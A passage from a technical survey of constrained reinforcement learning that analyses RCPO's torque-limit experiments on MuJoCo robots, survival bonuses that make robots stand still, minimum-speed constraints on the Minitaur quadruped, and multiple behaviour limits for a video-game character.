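$$\hat V(\lambda, s) = V_R(s) - \lambda V_{C,\gamma}(s),$$

where $V_{C,\gamma}$ is the discounted torque still to come. The multiplier follows the standard update, but the cost in this update is the true average torque, measured over whole runs. The discounted torque thus determines the direction in which the penalty pushes the policy, and the average determines how hard it pushes.

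The average cost and the discounted cost can rank policies differently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first hundred steps carry 63% of the total weight in the discounted cost. A robot that uses 50% torque for a hundred steps and 10% for the next nine hundred has an average of 14%, well within the limit, but its discounted average is 35%. A robot that uses a steady 30% exceeds the limit but has a lower discounted cost. Because of such cases, the convergence proof needs an assumption linking the two costs.

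The proof also requires the critic to learn fastest, the actor more slowly and the multiplier slowest of all, with the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one shrinking towards zero. The policy then barely changes while the critic learns, and the multiplier barely changes while the actor learns. In the robot experiments, the multiplier's learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the actor's was 600 times as high. But the critic's rate was only half the actor's, so the experiments did not follow the order that the proof requires.

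One experiment tested what the critic contributes by comparing RCPO with a plain Lagrangian method that learns from whole runs. A simulated Mars rover had to cross a grid on which shorter routes passed more rocks, with the probability of a crash limited to 1% in one version and 50% in another. RCPO learned faster in both versions, and its results varied less. The rover could have kept its risk low by staying in the safe area where it started, but each step carried a penalty of 0.01, which adds up to a discounted total of 1 if the rover never leaves.

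### What the convergence theorem guarantees

In the paper's Theorem 2, $\Theta$ is the set of policy network weights for which the policy meets the true limit, and $\Theta_\gamma$ is the set of local minima of the discounted cost, where no small change in the weights lowers that cost. If every member of $\Theta_\gamma$ is also in $\Theta$, RCPO converges with probability 1 to a fixed point whose policy meets the true limit.

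If the policy stayed above the limit, the multiplier would grow without bound, until the reward had almost no effect and training did little except lower the discounted torque. Training would then end at a local minimum of the discounted torque, which satisfies the limit by assumption.

Nobody can check every local minimum of a neural network, so Tessler and colleagues base their argument on the zero-torque policy. This policy is feasible, and it minimises both the average and the discounted cost because torque cannot be negative. They write that if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any starting weights, the discounted cost can validly be used to find a feasible solution.

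If the average torque has local minima above the limit, the algorithm may stop at one of them, and the constraint then discourages torque without enforcing the limit. If the average has no such minima but the discounted cost is a poor proxy for it, a designer can go back to learning from whole runs, but loses the critic's advantages.

The theorem gives no lower bound on reward, so a robot that ends up motionless is consistent with it. As in the worked example, the multiplier falls while the robot rests, and once it reaches zero the actor trains on the plain reward. RCPO can therefore converge to a motionless policy only if no small change to that policy would increase the plain reward. That depends on the reward function, which in several of the six tasks includes a term for merely staying upright.

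A real training run also ends long before it reaches the limit that the theorem describes. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the multiplier falls by about one ten-millionth per update while the robot is at rest. If the multiplier has grown large enough to stop the robot, training may well end before the multiplier falls enough for the robot to start moving again.

### Six robots with a 25% limit

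The six robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Swimmer is a chain of links in a fluid, Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid resembles a person. Tessler and colleagues trained each robot for a million steps with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, and compared RCPO with fixed penalties. The table gives average torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty 0.1 | Fixed penalty 100 | RCPO |
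|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24%, 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364.1 | 13.6%, 823.5 | 17.8%, 266.1 | 25.2%, 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2610.7 | 15.7%, 865.9 | 14.3%, 329.4 | 26%, 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617.1 | 28.5%, 1151.8 | 30.5%, 119.4 | 24.3%, 606.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2989.5 | 13.87%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313.1 | 16.6%, 1012.2 | 16.7%, 957.2 | 15.2%, 1031.5 |

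HalfCheetah shows collapse most clearly. Its reward is forward speed minus a small amount for effort, with nothing for staying upright. The robot with a fixed penalty of 0.1 had a reward of −0.4, so it made practically no progress. With a much smaller penalty of 0.00001, the robot's torque was 40.8%, well over the limit. RCPO's robot ran, but its torque of 26.7% was slightly over the limit. RCPO also slightly exceeded the limit in Hopper and Walker2d, and the researchers describe its solutions as feasible or nearly so.

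They suggest that fixed penalties failed because an untrained agent earns little reward, so a large penalty dominates early training. The agent may then settle on low torque before it has learned that running is rewarded. RCPO's multiplier started at zero and rose very slowly, which gave the robots time to learn to move. ANYmal's designers did something similar by raising their penalties gradually.

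The collapsed HalfCheetah still used nearly 14% torque, probably because of exploration noise. The policy draws each motor's torque from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation come from a neural network, and the reported figures include this noise. A mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.17 would give an average absolute torque of about 14%. A robot in these experiments can therefore stop making progress while its torque remains well above zero.

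Because the limit applies to an average over runs, a designer could choose at random between the unconstrained policy and the collapsed one at the start of each run. In HalfCheetah, choosing the unconstrained policy 54% of the time would match RCPO's torque of 26.7% and earn about 1,600, compared with RCPO's 1547.1. RCPO thus did roughly as well as a robot that runs unconstrained in about half its episodes and does nothing in the rest, much like the optimal policy in the worked example. In Hopper, a similar mixture of the unconstrained policy and the one with a penalty of 0.1 would earn about 2,000 at RCPO's torque, far more than RCPO's 1138.5. RCPO avoided the collapse seen in HalfCheetah, but these figures do not show that it found the best policies the limit allowed.

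RCPO did worse on Walker2d. The agent without a penalty already met the 25% limit, with an average torque of 24.6%, and earned 3364.1. RCPO used slightly more torque and earned 591.6. Tessler and colleagues found that RCPO outperforms the fixed penalties that satisfy the limit, except on Walker2d. RCPO is identical to the unconstrained algorithm when its multiplier is zero, so the most likely explanation is that torque exceeded 25% earlier in training and the resulting penalty steered the robot towards a poor gait. A limit that the best known policy satisfies can still do harm if policies earlier in training violate it.

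### Survival bonuses

The Ant figures look better than they are because they include a bonus that the robot can probably earn by doing nothing. Gymnasium's documentation for the current version of *Ant* lists a bonus of 1 for every step in which the robot is "healthy", which chiefly means that its torso is between 0.2 and 1 metre above the ground. An episode lasts 1,000 steps unless the robot leaves this range. The older Gym documentation, closer to the version used in 2018, lists the same bonus. The robot starts with its torso at 0.75 metres, and on four legs it can probably stay in the range without any torque.

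A motionless Ant would therefore collect 1,000 in bonuses. It would receive no penalty for effort, and its penalty for contact with the ground could not exceed about 40 per episode, because the simulator clips the forces. Its total reward would be between roughly 960 and 1,000. The two heavier fixed penalties produced rewards of 957.2 and 1012.2, and RCPO produced 1031.5. These results suggest that nearly all of RCPO's reward in this task could have come from staying upright. Tessler and colleagues do not report how far the robot walked.

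The constrained Ant probably moved slightly. An average torque of 15.2% on eight motors incurs an effort penalty of at least 92 points per full episode, so to reach 1031.5 the Ant must have earned at least 124 points for forward movement. That corresponds to about 6 metres in 50 seconds of simulated time. The same calculation gives at least 43 metres for the unconstrained Ant.

RCPO also left almost 10 percentage points of the Ant's torque allowance unused. Using the unconstrained policy in 46% of episodes and RCPO's policy in the rest would have raised the average to the 25% limit and the reward to about 1,160. The unused allowance and the reward close to the survival bonus both suggest that RCPO's policy was close to doing nothing.

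Survival bonuses can lead a robot to stand still even without a torque limit. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained robots by trying random changes to simple deterministic policies and keeping what helped. In the tasks with survival bonuses (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), their method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. They say these policies are probably local optima, because the bonuses discourage the early falls that come with learning to walk. They suspect that the designers added the bonuses to help randomised policies, whose noise keeps the robot moving anyway.

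The bonus also distorts scores. Humanoid receives 5 points per step, so a robot that stands still for a full episode earns almost 5,000, and one that topples forward at the end earns more than 5,000. Earlier researchers had counted a score of 2,500 or 5,280 as success. Mania, Guy and Recht considered those thresholds meaningless as a test of walking and required 6,000. By this standard, none of the Humanoids in the torque experiments learned to walk, or even to stand for long. RCPO's score of 606.1 equals the bonus for staying up for about 120 steps. Its robot met the torque limit, at 24.3%, but fell early in the episode.

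Mania, Guy and Recht subtracted the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) also reports Humanoids that stood still, and the same remedy. But removing the bonus is not always best. In *Learning to Locomote*, researchers trained a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step and tested all the policies without a bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus, the robot tended to fall forward instead of learning a gait, and with a bonus of 5 it tended to stand still.

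An inactive constrained agent usually starts to move as the multiplier falls. The bonus can prevent this, because the plain reward may favour rest even when the multiplier is zero. Lowering the penalty or improving the multiplier update cannot correct this, because the problem is in the reward.

### Later experiments with torque limits

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) later used the same torque measure as advice that an agent was free to reject. It added a bonus for average torque below 25% and let the algorithm learn how much weight to give that bonus, with the original task reward as the only goal. In Hopper, two versions of the algorithm first reduced torque and then raised it again, and they earned far more reward than RCPO. The comparison is unfair to RCPO as a constrained method, since the others had no torque limit to respect. But the results do show that favoring low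 torque early in training was a mistake for the original task in Hopper, and that an agent could recover once it was allowed to give the bonus less weight.

Low torque early in training is not enough to diagnose collapse, because an agent can lower its torque first and still learn to move within its constraints. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) presents ROGER, which adapts the weights of reward and penalties during learning. With ROGER, the Hopper agent mainly reduced torque and tilt for the first 50,000 steps. Its performance then rose steadily while torque stayed low, and over all of training it violated its constraints less often than an agent with the default reward.

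*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids the problem with averages by limiting the discounted sum of torque, which an ordinary critic can estimate. The agents learned from recorded data on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The data came from two policies, a low-reward one that met the torque limit and a high-reward one that exceeded it. An agent has to combine the two, because copying the feasible policy would reproduce its low reward.

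Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies, which makes it less likely that all of them get stuck in the same place. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) combined such a population with an RCPO learner and set the limit on average torque at 40%. The simplest combination worked badly because the evolutionary part selected policies by reward alone, which filled the learner's memory with high-torque behaviour and undid the effect of the multiplier. In HalfCheetah, even agents with large fixed penalties cut their torque quickly at first, then increased it as their reward grew.

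Their algorithm, ECRL, instead sorts the population by *stochastic ranking*. It compares neighbouring policies in pairs:

1. If both policies meet the limit, the one with more reward ranks higher.
2. Otherwise, with a small fixed probability, reward still decides.
3. In all remaining cases, the policy with the smaller violation ranks higher.

A motionless policy loses to any feasible policy that gets more reward, and sometimes to an infeasible one, so fast policies slightly over the limit can survive long enough to produce feasible descendants. If selection were based only on violations, a feasible moving policy would have no advantage over a motionless one.

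In Hopper and Swimmer, only ECRL met the limit. In Ant every method met it, even one that ignored torque, so the limit hardly mattered there. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d no method met it, although ECRL came closest. By contrast, all six unpenalised agents in the 2018 experiments used less than 40% torque, but they were weaker agents. Their HalfCheetah earned about 3,000, whereas evolved agents with very small penalties reached about 7,500, presumably by driving their motors harder. How tight a torque limit is depends partly on how well the algorithm can learn the task without it.

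More recent work limits peak torque rather than average torque. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained HalfCheetah with a cost that is zero as long as every joint stays below half of its maximum torque. If any joint exceeds that level, the cost is the excess at the joint using the most torque, and the limit applies to the highest cost in the run. Resting gives the robot no advantage, because gentle movement also has zero cost. The same is true under the cap on every step in the worked example.

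The theory is weaker for a limit on peaks. The researchers prove that such a limit can leave a duality gap even when Slater's condition holds. In their two-state example, the best feasible policy earns 25.7, while the lowest upper bound any multiplier can give is 64.8. They therefore replace the multiplier with a rule that improves reward while the peak is acceptable and reduces the peak when it is not. All the methods they compared on HalfCheetah were safe during training. When the researchers changed gravity afterwards, their method kept the peak below its limit and earned the most reward.

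### RCPO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

RCPO is still a standard baseline. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reproduction of the original experiments, and OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists RCPO among the software library's supported methods. *SB-TRPO* (2025) includes RCPO in tests with a cost limit of zero. *Situational-Constrained Sequential Resources Allocation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses it as a baseline, but approximates the constraints because RCPO cannot directly express a limit that applies only in certain situations.

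Some newer applications have limits that doing nothing can violate. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes RCPO as a representative algorithm for saving energy while limiting violations of the required climate. Switching everything off would save the most energy, but in cold weather it would break the climate limit. In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assign transport tasks to driverless vehicles under a limit on average delay, which a parked fleet would soon exceed. An RCPO variant had not satisfied this limit reliably. The agent received its reward and delay only after the last task, so it could not attribute the delay to particular decisions. The researchers replaced this variant with an evolutionary method that compares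 whole policies and needs no feedback on single decisions.

RCPO's main weakness in current benchmarks is that it exceeds limits. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with a newer algorithm, EVO, on navigation tasks and on MuJoCo robots with a speed limit. In the speed tasks, each step above the permitted speed adds 1 to the cost, and the total may not exceed 25 in a run of up to 1,000 steps. A robot that stood still would incur no cost. RCPO's agents frequently broke the limits, and in one navigation task they earned slightly more reward than EVO's but violated the limit substantially.

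## Minimum energy at a required speed: a four-legged robot

A robot can always meet a torque limit by doing nothing, but not a minimum speed. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) therefore swapped the roles of reward and cost in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They required a four-legged robot to reach a given speed and trained it to do so using as little power as possible.

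The researchers originally set out to reduce excessive movement. Policies trained only on task reward often switch the motors rapidly between extreme commands, which engineers call bang-bang control. This can score well in simulation, but on a real robot it wastes energy and wears out the hardware. The usual remedy is a fixed penalty on effort, but the researchers wanted to avoid having to search for the right weight.

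### Exchanging objective and constraint

Let the reward be forward speed, the cost motor power and $\bar r$ the required average speed. Because the critic estimates discounted sums, the requirement becomes $\bar V = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$, which is 50 for a speed of 0.5 m/s and $\gamma = 0.99$. The problem is then

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[Q_c(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[Q_r(s,a)\bigr] \ge \bar V,$$

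where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the discounted speed and power still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. A robot that stands still has a $Q_r$ of zero, so it violates the constraint.

An untrained robot also fails to reach the required speed. Bohez and colleagues therefore reject CPO and similar methods, which start from a feasible policy and try to keep every update within the limits, because a robot has no feasible policy until it learns to walk. In practice, CPO can repair an infeasible policy with updates that ignore the objective, but here the robot would have to learn to walk from those updates.

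A Lagrangian method can start anywhere. The multiplier now weights speed instead of power:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a) = \lambda\,\bigl(Q_r(s,a) - \bar V\bigr) - Q_c(s,a).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the robot is too slow and falls while the robot is faster than required. For a given $\lambda$, the best policy is the same as under a fixed penalty of $1/\lambda$ on power, so a larger multiplier corresponds to a smaller penalty.

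If the multiplier overshoots, the robot now runs faster than necessary and wastes power. It stops only if the multiplier is too small.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further by setting the reward to zero and expressing the whole task as constraints. A policy that does nothing then satisfies the constraints only if doing nothing accomplishes the task.

### A bounded multiplier

The multiplier keeps growing until the robot has learned to walk fast enough, which may take a long time. Very large values, or large swings in them, make actor-critic training unstable. Bohez and colleagues therefore divide the whole expression by $1+\lambda$:

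$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\bigl(Q_r - \bar V\bigr) \;-\; \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,Q_c.$$

The two weights add up to 1, so the combined value stays bounded however large $\lambda$ becomes. The algorithm adjusts the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps $\lambda$ positive, and caps $\lambda$ so that the weight on power doesn't fall below a small $\epsilon$.

Training starts at this cap, with almost all the weight on speed. The robot can learn to move while the penalty on power is small, and that penalty grows only once the robot is fast enough. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps its multiplier positive through a logarithm and clips it between two bounds, although its constraint limits power.

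### One multiplier per state

A robot can meet a requirement on average speed by alternating between stops and bursts, as the three-action robot did when it had to earn a minimum reward. To get a steady pace, Bohez and colleagues apply the requirement to every state the policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[Q_r(s,a)\bigr] \ge \bar V \quad \text{for every visited } s.$$

Each state then needs its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and a walking robot has infinitely many states. The researchers therefore train a neural network to learn the multipliers, assuming that similar states need similar ones. The critic outputs the predicted future speed, the predicted future power and $\lambda(s)$. For each state in a training batch, the update raises $\lambda(s)$ if the predicted speed falls short of the requirement and lowers it otherwise. Training can thus give speed more weight when the robot has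 just stumbled than when it is in full stride.

The constraint applies to the discounted speed from each state onwards, not to the speed at each instant. With 100 decisions per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, it covers roughly the next second. Suppose the required speed is 0.5 m/s and a robot repeatedly stops for five seconds and then runs for five. Running at 1 m/s would give an average of 0.5 m/s, but the robot would have to run at about 77 m/s to satisfy the constraint at the start of each stop. If the stops and runs last a tenth of a second each, 1.05 m/s is enough. The constraint therefore rules out long stops but still allows the speed to vary within a stride.

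### The Minitaur experiment

Minitaur is a small four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics with two motors per leg. Bohez and colleagues trained it in simulation, on rough terrain that changed with every episode and that the robot could not see. They added sensor noise, a delay of 20 milliseconds and random pushes, and varied physical properties such as mass and friction. Each episode lasted 30 seconds. They calculated power with a model of the electric motors and added a penalty for collisions between the legs and the body. The results below are averages over four training runs, with 100 test episodes for each.

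With a fixed penalty on power and no speed requirement, the robot either stood still or ran to the end of the course. A penalty weight of 0.003 gave 0.0 m/s at 55 W, and a weight of 0.001 gave 1.25 m/s at 775 W. Lighter penalties doubled the power without raising the speed, probably because the robot was already reaching the end of the course before time ran out.

This resembles the jump between resting and running in the worked example, where no weight favoured walking, but seems to have a different cause. The constrained agent later reached 0.55 m/s at 143 W. At a weight of 0.003, that policy scores $0.55 - 0.003 \times 143 = 0.12$, compared with −0.16 for standing still and −1.08 for full speed. Of these three policies, the 0.55 m/s one is best at any weight between about 0.0011 and 0.0062. The researchers had therefore tried a suitable weight, but the robot learned to stand still. The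 fixed penalty probably dominated early training, which is the explanation Tessler and colleagues gave for their robots.

A fixed penalty can work on this robot. In *Sim-to-Real* (2018), which Steven Bohez also co-wrote, a Minitaur learned to run with a fixed weight of 0.008 on power, and the paper reports that learning was robust to a wide range of weights. The goal was to run fast rather than at a moderate speed, and the penalty counted mechanical power, which is zero when the motors do not turn, so the weights in the two papers are not directly comparable.

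Bohez and colleagues also tested a stronger baseline, which capped the reward at the target speed so that extra speed added no reward. The table gives the difference from the target speed in m/s, then the power.

| Target (m/s) | Penalty 0.003 | Penalty 0.001 | Penalty 0.0003 | Penalty 0.0001 | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10, 36 W | −0.01, 104 W | +0.07, 112 W | +0.10, 245 W | +0.01, 127 W |
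| 0.2 | −0.20, 46 W | −0.01, 210 W | +0.15, 207 W | +0.23, 400 W | +0.03, 107 W |
| 0.3 | −0.30, 50 W | +0.06, 155 W | +0.16, 213 W | +0.24, 430 W | +0.04, 90 W |
| 0.4 | −0.40, 54 W | +0.06, 196 W | +0.11, 306 W | +0.32, 628 W | +0.05, 133 W |
| 0.5 | −0.50, 61 W | +0.13, 251 W | +0.13, 333 W | +0.26, 808 W | +0.05, 143 W |

The robot stood still at every target speed under the heaviest penalty, and under lighter penalties it moved but usually ran too fast. At a target of 0.5 m/s, the constrained agent exceeded the target by only 0.05 m/s and used 43% less power than the agent with the best fixed penalty.

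The constraint prevented standing still, but it did not guarantee the least power. With a target of 0.1 m/s, the constrained agent used 127 W, while the agent with a penalty of 0.001 used 104 W but fell just short of the target. The constrained agents also used more power at a target of 0.1 m/s than at 0.3 m/s. A robot that moves at 0.34 m/s using 90 W also meets a requirement of 0.1 m/s, so the agent trained for the lower speed missed a better feasible policy.

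The per-state constraint may not have been needed to prevent long stops here. A robot that ran at 1.25 m/s for 40% of the time and stood still otherwise would average 0.5 m/s at about 343 W, more than twice the power of the steady gait. Unlike in the worked example, a steady pace uses much less power, so minimising power already discourages stopping.

The per-state multipliers did help during training. With a single multiplier and a target of 0.5 m/s, the robot alternated between moving too slowly with little power and too fast with a lot of power. Training eventually converged, but inefficiently. With one multiplier per state, the speed stayed closer to the target and the robot used slightly less power.

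### Later results on multiplier networks

That advantage does not seem general. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), which used a multiplier network to enforce safety from every starting state, named oscillation as an unsolved problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found severe oscillation when such networks learn by plain gradient steps, the kind of update Bohez and colleagues used.

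They give two reasons why a network can be worse than a single number. A network generalises, so a high multiplier at a hazard can spread to nearby safe states. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, the training data no longer contain it, so the network can forget the penalty there. To reduce the oscillation, Zhang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty that responds immediately to violations. They also compute a target value for each multiplier and train the network to match it. In eight simulated tasks, their method gave the best overall balance of reward and safety. A version that kept the quadratic penalty but trained the network by gradient steps oscillated more.

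Bohez and colleagues showed the stabilising effect for only one robot at one target speed, so the newer results are stronger evidence on this point. Researchers still use per-state multipliers, for example in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) for autonomous driving and in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) for robots that learn from human corrections.

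### One policy for several speeds

An operator will usually want to change a robot's speed, so Bohez and colleagues trained a single policy on target speeds drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 m/s. The policy, the critic and the multiplier each received the target as an extra input.

No fixed penalty worked across this range of target speeds. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the robot came within 0.02 m/s of every target up to 0.3 m/s but fell 0.1 m/s short at 0.5 m/s. With a weight of 0.0003, it was almost exact at 0.5 m/s but exceeded the 0.1 m/s target by 0.21 m/s. The constrained policy met every target and never exceeded one by more than 0.05 m/s. At a target of zero, it correctly stood still.

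At 0.5 m/s, the more flexible policy used 361 W, compared with 143 W for the agent trained only at that speed. The researchers suggest that different speeds require different gaits and that their simple network could not learn them all.

The policy failed above the trained range of speeds. With a target of 0.6 m/s, it reached 0.56 m/s and its power more than doubled to 774 W. It had learned to change speed mainly by changing its stride length, and the stride it used for this target led to collisions that had not occurred at lower speeds. A speed constraint during training therefore gives no guarantee at speeds outside the trained range.

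*Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) addresses the same problem by penalising energy per distance instead of energy per second, so the same power incurs a smaller penalty at a higher speed. A single policy learned to switch from walking to trotting, and then to trotting with a flight phase, as the speed rose, although the penalty's weight still needed careful tuning.

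### Cart-pole, humanoid and a real arm

Three standard simulated tasks tested the method against bang-bang control. The reward for each step lay between 0 and 1, and the constraint required an average reward of 0.9. The comparison agents trained either without a term for effort or with the benchmark's own reward, which includes a bonus for gentle control.

In the cart-pole task, a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. The constrained agent's average effort was 0.30, compared with 1.92 for an agent trained without an effort term and 0.73 for one trained with the benchmark's reward. All three performed the task about equally well. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, the constrained agent's effort was 5.6, compared with 37.2 and 27.5 for the other two, partly because it kept the humanoid's legs closer together.

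When the humanoid had to walk, the constrained agent used less effort than the other agents (21.6, compared with 26.8 and 29.6) but also earned less reward. In the second half of the episodes it earned 0.903, barely more than the required 0.9, whereas the others earned more than 0.98. Walking more slowly takes less effort, so the constrained agent gained nothing by exceeding the requirement. A designer who uses such a constraint should expect the agent to earn little more than the required reward, and should set the requirement accordingly.

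The only test on hardware used a Sawyer robot arm, which had to move a cube to a target position while keeping it visible to a camera 95% of the time. Holding the cube still in plain view would have satisfied this constraint, but the trained arm did not do this because the objective here rewarded closeness to the target. It first learned to keep the cube visible and then to reach for the target, moving around the obstacles in front of the camera.

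### When the achievable speed is unknown

To set a minimum speed, a designer has to know how fast the robot can go. If the requirement is impossible, the multiplier stays at its cap and training puts almost no weight on saving power. If the requirement is too low, the robot may move very slowly. A per-state requirement can also be impossible in only some states. Bohez and colleagues give the example of a pendulum, which cannot earn the required reward while it is still swinging up, and suggest letting the requirement depend on the state.

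Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, avoid having to choose a number. They minimise energy $F$ among the policies that achieve the highest possible task reward $J$:

$$\min_\pi F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi').$$

A second policy, trained on task reward alone, provides a running estimate of the maximum task reward. When the main policy gets less task reward than the second, the multiplier on task reward rises. Standing still violates the constraint as long as the second policy has learned to move. But no policy can exceed the maximum, so Slater's condition fails and the standard bound on the multiplier no longer applies.

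The researchers tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, which had to run as fast as possible. The robot reached a peak of 2.86 m/s, compared with 2.12 m/s for ordinary training without an energy penalty and 1.37 to 1.64 m/s with eight different fixed penalties. A real robot reached about 2.5 m/s with the same policy. The energy-saving robot ran faster than the unpenalised one, so ordinary training can give a poor estimate of the maximum speed. Mahankali and colleagues suspect that the changing weight on energy helped the robot learn. On flat ground at low speeds, however, the method used more energy than a well-tuned fixed penalty.

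### Energy and task performance in 2025 and 2026

Recent research supports giving the task priority over energy, but mostly without a minimum speed. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, use neither a constraint nor a multiplier. For each update, their method computes one gradient for the task, $g_R$, and one for energy, $g_E$, and removes from the energy gradient the part that lies along the task gradient:

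$$g_{E\perp R} = g_E - \frac{g_R^{\top} g_E}{g_R^{\top} g_R}\, g_R.$$

A small step along what remains reduces energy and leaves the task reward approximately unchanged. The method also shrinks this step if it is larger than the task step. Across ten simulated tasks, it reduced energy use, measured as total torque, by an average of 64% with about the same task performance.

The same paper's comparisons show that inaction is still a problem for other methods. With a fixed energy weight of 0.1, a simulated dog crawled when it should have run, although the same weight worked well for walking. A variant that removed the overlap only when the two gradients conflicted, and did not limit the energy step, made humanoids fall over with hardly any actuation. *PCHC* (2026) also warns that too large an energy weight may prevent a humanoid from standing up.

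A real Unitree Go2 drew about 20% less current when walking with policies trained by Peri and colleagues' method than with policies trained using a hand-tuned penalty. The policies were also rewarded for moving like the robot's factory controller. Without that reward, one policy walked on two legs and dragged the other two, which kept total torque low. A minimum speed would not have prevented this, because the robot was moving as required. If idle legs are unacceptable, the designer has to rule them out separately.

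*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for following speed commands with a power penalty that grew over the first 12,000 training iterations. Its constraints covered only hardware limits such as torque and joint speed. The simulated Go2 used 56% less energy per unit of distance than one trained with a conventional reward, and it handled rough terrain about as well. A gradually rising penalty can therefore work without a minimum-speed constraint.

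It did not work when the researchers removed the robot's map of the terrain. The robot then walked too little for them to measure energy per distance meaningfully. The simulated Minitaur could not see its terrain either, yet it kept moving under the speed constraint. The robots and terrains differ too much for a direct comparison, and Kordos and colleagues did not test whether a minimum speed would have kept their robot walking without the map.

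## Several behaviour limits at once: a video-game character

Minitaur had a single requirement to meet, whereas Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a video-game character to reach a goal under as many as five limits on its behaviour. With all five in force, the character met every limit but failed at the task. It learned to do both once the researchers made reaching the goal a constraint as well.

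The limits were needed because a character that players will see has to behave naturally while it does its job. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to cross a large map, but it jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view from side to side. Another agent, trained for the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to beat the game's built-in fighter by running away and ambushing it, which the designer had not intended.

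### The search for penalty weights

The researchers tested fixed penalties in the Arena, an enclosed 3D space where the character moves from a start tile to a goal tile. Both tiles, the lava ponds and a marker change position every episode. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The character also gains a little reward when it moves closer to the goal and loses a little when it moves away. On the way, it should keep the marker in view 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

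The researchers tried seven penalty weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained a separate agent for each combination of weights, for 3 million steps each.

| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | all met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
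| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | none met all three requirements and did well at the task |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking, so a wide range of weights worked. Avoiding lava interferes much more. The two successful combinations of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, so neither the sizes nor the ratio would have been easy to guess. Ramirez and colleagues note that tuning gets harder with several constraints because the designer has to choose the weights jointly. The largest search here used more than a billion steps of experience.

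Suitable weights may still exist between the values the researchers tried, and some of the agents might have improved with longer training. But a designer with three requirements could complete 343 training runs and still have no usable character.

### Limits that read as frequencies

Roy and colleagues replaced each penalty with a limit on an *indicator cost* $C_k$, which is 1 when behaviour $k$ occurs and 0 otherwise, like the earlier cost for a foot off the path. Its expected discounted sum is a probability multiplied by a known constant. If $Z = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^T$ is the total weight on all steps of an episode, then

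$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr{}_\pi(\text{behaviour } k) \le d_k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pr{}_\pi(\text{behaviour } k) \le \frac{d_k}{Z}.$$

The designer sets each limit directly, as the share of time the agent may show the behaviour. Each requirement therefore needs only code that detects the behaviour and a number between 0 and 1. As in RCPO, the critics estimate discounted costs, while the multiplier updates use undiscounted averages.

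In the Arena, the five limits were as follows.

| Behaviour | Largest permitted share of steps |
|---|---|
| Marker out of view | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Faster than 75% of top speed | 1% |
| Energy below the minimum | 1% |

Indicator costs also let the designer require the opposite of a behaviour by replacing $C_k$ with $1 - C_k$. In an ordinary reward function, changing a penalty into a bonus can have side effects. A bonus on every step encourages the agent to prolong the episode, as the survival bonuses did for simulated robots, and a penalty on every step encourages it to end the episode early.

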